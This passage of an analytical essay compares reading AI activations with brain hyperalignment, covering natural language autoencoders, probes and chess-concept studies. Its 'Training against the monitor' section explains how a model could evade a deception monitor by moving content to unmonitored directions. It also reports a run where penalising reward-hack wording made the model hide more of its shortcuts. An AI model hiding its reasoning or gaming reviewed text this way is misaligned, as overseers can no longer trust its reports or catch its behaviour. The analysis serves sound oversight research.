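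Better reconstruction does not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They also point out that the objective can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Learning that it is horizontal rules out half the options, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the best expected squared error doesn't change and the information earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that narrow down the possible activations. It kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

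Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for arbitrary codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes hidden in the exact wording. But the test would miss a swap of red and blue, because a careful paraphrase of "blue" still means blue.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a test that can detect such swaps. In artificial data where the truth was known, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs, meaning that the wording was false but the reconstruction depended on it. Substituting a separately trained reconstructor reduced the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. In a released NLA, changing a specific claim to a false alternative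 made a detectable difference for only about 2% of claims. The test is insensitive, so the real share is probably higher, but evidently we can infer little about any one claim from a good reconstruction score.

Like Bricman, Dingeto concludes that developers should train the model being read. Dingeto's method adds linear predictors during training to keep chosen content easy to decode. In a small language model with 160 million parameters, separately fitted probes could read that content reliably, although a new verbalizer stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. When Dingeto edited descriptions to make them false while raising their reconstruction scores, the probe still separated lies from truths with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without the extra training, it scored 0.51. But developers must choose the content in advance, so the method does not help with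 concepts they have not thought of.

### What brain recordings could add

Text is a much more practical route to human concepts than brain recordings, because it requires no scanner and can name a specific idea, while the SAE-to-brain maps mostly detect broad ones. Generating the text still takes substantial compute. After the initial stage, training the NLA for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The NLA produces about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes need far less compute once someone has decided what to look for.

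Brain recordings are more independent than an NLA's verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model it describes and learns its style from another AI model's summaries. All three may share the same mistakes, whereas a person's brain activity does not come from any of them. If a supposed concept of emotion also predicts activity in people who are hearing about emotions, that separately supports the label. But the evidence is only as specific as the scan, and human judgements are similarly independent and cost much less. Brain data therefore seem more useful for occasionally checking broad concepts than for reading a model from moment to moment.

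### Whether the model acts on the concept

As with brains, being able to decode a concept does not show that the system uses it. AI models are easier to test, because researchers can change an activation and run the model again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing NLA descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed something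 the model used to choose its answer.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker connection in a medical task. They gave language models 400 patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, identified 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time (its AUROC).

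The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations. They tested three methods on Qwen and a fourth on Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled medical concepts.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Changing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
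| Raising hazard-related SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching activations at one layer | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Strong push from "missed" towards "caught" | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Only the strong push corrected more cases than it spoiled, and it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers also calculated its direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it might do worse on new ones.

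The gap between what the model represents and what it does is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would have an AUROC of about 83%. The comparison of 98.2% with 45% also mixes two measures, since the AUROC does not depend on the model's threshold for raising an alarm.

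A failed intervention does not prove that the model ignores the concept either. Changing the SAE features altered no outcomes in either direction, perhaps because the intervention was too weak or the features were poor. The researchers trained that SAE on only the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, so its features were not very sparse. Still, an overseer in this study could have read the hazard from the activations but been unable to fix most of the errors. A reading can justify raising an alarm or sending a case to a doctor, but only an intervention that works shows that overseers can correct the model through that concept.

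### Whether the map holds on new inputs

Overseers often receive a copy of a model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task, rather than the model a map was fitted on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested existing NLAs on lightly fine-tuned copies. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. The NLAs could reveal what the fine-tuning was for before the fine-tuned model produced any output. They detected models that had become broadly misaligned better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but not as well as the best methods for comparing models.

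To guard against text inversion, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three copies of each of four models, each copy fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. The user's message and the formatting around it were identical for all three copies, so a verbalizer that names the right word at one of those positions cannot have got it from the text.

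Longer training can break a map. Dingeto found that the performance of probes fitted to a model fell almost to chance after 1,500 further training steps, although the model still contained the information. A new linear map with a shift, fitted on paired activations from before and after those steps, restored the probes in all nine cases without concept labels. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. The paired data are easy to get because both versions of the model can process the same text.

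*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) extends this approach to models from different families. One shared model writes the descriptions, and each model and layer has its own small adapter, much as hyperalignment uses one common space and a separate map for each brain. To add a new model, researchers can keep the shared model fixed and train only another adapter. They would still have to test each concept in the new model, because an adapter that works for topics and facts may not work for deceit.

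## Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Hyperalignment works between people, who have the same kind of brain and live in the same world, and whose thinking was not shaped by being scanned. A map between an AI model and people cannot rely on any of this. The model has no anatomy to match, its experience is different, it may use concepts that people lack, and its developers may train it against the tool used to read it. However, researchers can record and alter a model's activations far more easily than a brain's activity, so a bad map is easier to detect.

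### No matched anatomy

Hyperalignment starts from an approximate match between brains and uses rotations to correct it. In 2011, Haxby and colleagues used only voxels from one region that they could find in every participant. The whole-cortex version first aligns each brain anatomically to a standard surface, as *Hyperalignment* explains, and its searchlights then move information only to nearby tissue.

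Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model, if any, matches which area of the brain. Researchers usually try many pairings and keep the best, which raises the score expected by chance, as it does when comparing two AI models. A model with 48 layers and a cortex divided into 360 areas give 17,280 pairings. If researchers test each pairing on 200 sentences and the model has nothing in common with the brain, a single correlation will typically be within about 0.07 of zero, but the highest of 17,280 independent correlations will be about 0.28. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, as do neighbouring areas, so the effective number of pairings is smaller, but even the highest of 1,000 independent correlations would be about 0.23.

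Anatomy also provides a default match between brains. If a film reveals little about some voxels, a preference for nearby voxels can leave them roughly where the anatomical alignment put them. There is no such default between a layer and a brain area, so when there is too little data to determine the match, the result depends on noise or on the fitting method.

How well a human concept can be detected in a model can depend heavily on the layer examined. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied an 18-layer chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They trained simple classifiers to tell from its activations whether a position involved a human concept such as a knight outpost (a square from which enemy pawns cannot drive the knight away). In layers 2 to 5, the better classifiers were right about 70% to 85% of the time.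 By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50% to 65%, which is not far above guessing. An overseer who looked only at layer 15 might conclude that the model had no such concepts.

Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as drifting towards "alien representations". A simpler explanation is that those layers keep only what the model needs to choose a move. A person who has decided on a move may also have stopped thinking about outposts.

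The lack of matched anatomy is a practical problem rather than a fundamental one. Researchers can choose the layer using half of the data and test it on the other half, so the search does not inflate the final score. Even between brains, locations do not always have to match. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could predict activity at a patient's right-hemisphere electrodes from activity in other people's left hemispheres. Layers do correspond between two versions of the same model, because the later version usually starts as a copy of the earlier one.

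### Experience that people cannot share

Everyone in a hyperalignment study can watch *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. A model can also process films and books made for people, so paired data for these are easy to get. But people can't take in most of what a model learns from. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would finish about 7 billion words, while developers train large language models on trillions. Much of the material is also unsuitable for showing to people in a scanner. A page of machine code or a long table of sensor readings might only bore a volunteer, although the model has learned to predict what comes next.

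The paired data therefore cover a biased sample of what the model represents, and maps built from narrow samples were poor even between human brains. Adding more films and stories would improve the map only for the parts of the model that deal with that kind of material.

Chess offers some reassurance. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for humanlike play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted accurately from its activations. A method that looked for patterns in the activations without human labels also found several that people could interpret. Many of the human concepts became predictable at about the point in training when the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

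Two systems may not need shared experience to form similar concepts if they face the same problem. AlphaZero and a human player have the same board, pieces and goal, and either will lose if they ignore the safety of the king. Chess is therefore a favourable case for finding shared concepts. Language models predict the next word of a document, a problem people don't face in the same form, so the concepts that help with it could differ more from ours.

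Lomasov and colleagues also took classifiers trained on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so memorised openings are of no use. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The table gives the accuracy of the best of three kinds of classifier.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
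| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

With so few positions, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. But accuracy fell for every concept with all three kinds of classifier, so the overall decline is probably real. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers learned features that accompany a concept only in ordinary games. Training them on Chess960 instead did not clearly help, but 40 examples per concept may have been too few.

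The model's play declined more than the classifiers' performance did. Its rating fell from 2750, which is grandmaster level, to nearer that of an amateur, but the classifiers could still partly read the concepts in positions it played badly. An overseer's map may therefore still work on unfamiliar material where the model is no longer competent, so a clear reading of a concept doesn't show that the model is using it well.

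### Concepts that only the AI has

A map can go wrong without any sign of error if the AI represents something that never varies in the paired data. Suppose an AI's state has three coordinates and the human state has two. The paired data contain two examples:

- The AI state (1, 0, 0) goes with the human state (1, 0).
- The AI state (0, 1, 0) goes with the human state (0, 1).

A linear map from the AI to the human state is a table W with three rows and two columns. The examples determine the first two rows but not the third:

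W = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [*a*, *b*]].

Any values of *a* and *b* fit perfectly, because the third coordinate is zero in all the data. A common way to choose is to take the minimum-norm map, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which sets *a* and *b* to zero. Ridge regression gives the third row the same values, because its penalty charges for weights that do nothing to improve the fit. Now suppose the AI enters the state (1, 0, 5). The map gives

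(1, 0, 5)W = (1, 0) and (1, 0, 0)W = (1, 0).

The map therefore sends both AI states to the same human state, however large the third coordinate is. If the first coordinate stands for helping a customer, the overseer sees only that the AI is helping a customer. If the third coordinate is also zero in the held-out examples, the map will get a perfect score on them and the test will not reveal the problem.

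In real activations, few directions will be exactly zero, but small variation is hardly better. Suppose the squared values of the third coordinate add up to *s*² over the whole dataset, and the coordinate is unrelated to the other two. Even if it has a genuine effect on the human state, ridge regression will recover only a fraction of it:

s² / (s² + λ),

where λ sets the penalty. With *s*² = 0.01 and λ = 1, the fraction is about 1%. If the correct weight is 1, a value of 5 should move the reading by 5, but it will move it by only 0.05.

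An overseer can check for this kind of failure without knowing what the third coordinate means. The paired data cover only the first two coordinates, so the part of (1, 0, 5) outside them is (0, 0, 5). That part makes up 25/26, or 96%, of the state's squared length, which is a clear warning that the map is discarding most of the state. In practice this check could be too sensitive, because almost any new document will produce some activity outside the paired data. It would also miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar coordinates, such as (1, 1, 0), which might mean something new.

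The warning does not show whether the gap is in the data or in human concepts. The third coordinate might represent grief, which people know well but a set of chess positions would not evoke. More varied paired data would then solve the problem. But if people have no concept that matches the coordinate, scanning more of them will not help.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found in AlphaZero a real counterpart to the third coordinate. They recorded AlphaZero's activations for positions from its own games and from human games. At one layer, the activations varied along 8,269 dimensions for its own games and 7,857 for human games, so about 5% of the dimensions appeared only in AlphaZero's games. Because all of these activations come from AlphaZero, the comparison shows which of its internal states don't occur in response to human play, but it doesn't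 show that people could never understand those states.

Researchers disagree about whether such gaps will shrink as AI improves. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that they will. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect them to grow. They accept that the gaps may have seemed to narrow while models were approaching human ability, but argue that superhuman systems will widen them, because people do not yet know how to do what those systems can do. They also doubt that the concepts people and models seem to share are quite the same. For example, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the model's concept its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways.

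In *Beneficial Misalignment*, Cheung (2026) also expects representations to diverge, and welcomes it. Like Hewitt and colleagues, Cheung uses the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Cheung, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play this move, and it helped AlphaGo win. The move is better evidence of AlphaGo's skill than of unfamiliar concepts. AlphaGo may have recognised a pattern that people don't, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest, or it may have combined familiar ideas with a better estimate of where they lead.

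Cheung concludes that people should judge AI by whether it achieves their goals rather than by whether it thinks as they do. This is reasonable when they can check the result, as with the score of a game. But an overseer most needs to know what the AI represents in cases like ARC's example of the diamond and the altered camera, where people can't tell a good outcome from a bad one by looking.

### Teaching people an AI's concepts

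People can sometimes learn a concept that they lacked. Schut and colleagues tried to teach some of AlphaZero's to four leading grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. They found and taught the concepts in four steps:

1. Compare the moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse alternatives it had considered, and look for a direction *v* that separates them, so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻. Here z⁺ is an activation from the preferred line of play and z⁻ one from the alternative.
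2. Train a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept, and keep the concept only if that version improves on new examples.
3. Keep the concepts that AlphaZero's own games explain better than human games do.
4. Give each grandmaster some chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, show them how AlphaZero would play, and then test them on new puzzles.

The second step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Many of the candidate directions may not have been useful concepts, so this figure doesn't show that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are too strange to teach. Four grandmasters took part in the final step.

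| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, though Schut and colleagues also describe a case where the learning failed. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the smallest gain could be one extra puzzle. Every player received the lesson, so it is hard to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice or easier puzzles. The results still suggest that a concept found in a network's activations, without a human label, can be useful to a person.

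It is less clear that overseers could learn such concepts in general. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can, with help, learn what lies just beyond their present ability. World champions are closer to AlphaZero in skill than anyone else, so a concept they can learn might be far beyond an ordinary player. Chess also has an agreed measure of success. A grandmaster can learn to choose better moves without being able to explain them, but someone overseeing an AI system would need to recognise the concept in new situations and judge whether it is harmful.

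Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for such concepts. A language model has an embedding for each word in its vocabulary. Their method adds one new embedding and trains only that embedding, using examples of preferred answers. People can then use the new word in ordinary prompts. One word they trained stands for a human idea of response length and lets people control how long the answers are. Another makes the answers more varied. A third stands for the model's own idea of a good answer, which people can study by looking at the answers the word produces.

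In the three-coordinate example, a new word could name the third coordinate. If people learned to recognise what it stands for, the human state would have a third coordinate too, and new paired data could determine the missing row of the map. The map would then send (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 0) to different human states.

New words are useful even though existing words may be able to describe the same ideas at length. Hewitt and colleagues point out how hard it would be to talk about houses if everyone had to describe one each time. Short words can also combine, as in "houseboat". The natural language autoencoders described earlier have only existing words to work with. A serious limitation of new words is that they can work in a prompt before anyone understands them. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it, so people would still have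 to study how the model uses the word.

### Training against the monitor

A brain scan does not normally change how the brain works. The closest exception is neurofeedback, which requires people's cooperation and lasts only a short time. But developers could include a monitor's reading in an AI model's training, which would then change the model in whatever way improves its score.

Suppose a monitor reads deception from the first of two coordinates, while the rest of the model acts on their sum. In the state (2, 0), the monitor reads 2 and the deceptive behaviour has strength 2. If developers penalise the reading during training, the model could avoid the penalty by moving to (0, 0), which removes the deception, or to (0, 2), where the monitor reads 0 but the behaviour is as strong as before. Training will favour (0, 2) if the deception earns a reward elsewhere in training.

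Google observed a similar effect in a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts, quotes the results from a longer safety report that Google published alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google penalized the written reasoning for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended.

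| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the second measure tracks the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its wording alone would have seen a large improvement, although it was taking more shortcuts than before.

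In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. But the incident concerned text, and activations might be harder to disguise. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still solve the task, whereas it may need an internal representation of the shortcut to take it. Activations could still change in a way that defeats a particular monitor, because the model can keep the information while moving it to a different direction, as in the example with two coordinates.

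The simplest precaution is to keep the monitor out of training and use it only to check the result. Even then, some pressure can return if developers discard the models that the monitor flags. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are deceptive, and the monitor catches eight of them without any false alarms. Only two of the remaining 92 are deceptive, which is a clear improvement. But the monitor cannot detect those two, so using it again will achieve nothing. A separate check that played no part in the selection would be more useful.

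Training can also make a model easier to read, as Dingeto's method does. But the model may be able to satisfy the training objective while hiding the content, so developers would have to test for that with readers that took no part in the training.

### Exact recordings and tests by intervention

AI models are much easier to measure than brains. Running the same input again gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so there is no noise ceiling. Researchers can also record a model's activations for millions of inputs.

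More importantly, altering activations provides a direct test of a map. The one in the three-coordinate example treats (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 0) as the same state. Suppose a later part of the model computes

output = h₁ + 2h₃,

where h₁ and h₃ are the first and third coordinates. The two states give outputs of 11 and 1. The map has merged two states that the model treats very differently, and the researcher can discover this without having any idea what the third coordinate stands for. If the outputs had been equal for many different inputs, the map's omission would have mattered less.

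Intervention can also test whether a direction has the meaning people have given it. Schut and colleagues amplified concept directions inside AlphaZero and checked how this affected its moves. In a language model, an overseer could predict how the answers should change, push the activation along the supposed direction for lying, and compare the effect with that of an equally large push in a random direction. This comparison is needed because a large enough push in any direction will change something. In the medical study by Basu and colleagues, changing random concepts corrected more missed hazards than changing the hazard concepts did.

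These tests may create activations that the model would never produce by itself, and its response to them could reveal little about its normal behaviour. The tests also require access to the model's activations, which some overseers lack. The study of GPT-4's colour judgements, for example, had to rely on the model's answers.

Complete access to a network's calculations is also not enough to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues note that this access already exists and that nobody considers it sufficient. They compare the situation to that of the worm *C. elegans*, whose entire nervous system researchers have mapped but cannot explain. Exact data help test an explanation, but someone still has to find one at a level of detail that people can use.

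When researchers map concepts between a model and people, they can alter the model's state as they like, but they must infer the human state from a noisy scan or from what people report, and they can hardly ever alter it directly. With two AI models, they can observe and alter both states directly. They can therefore translate a concept direction from one model to the other, push the second model along it and check whether its behaviour changes in the same way as the first model's did.
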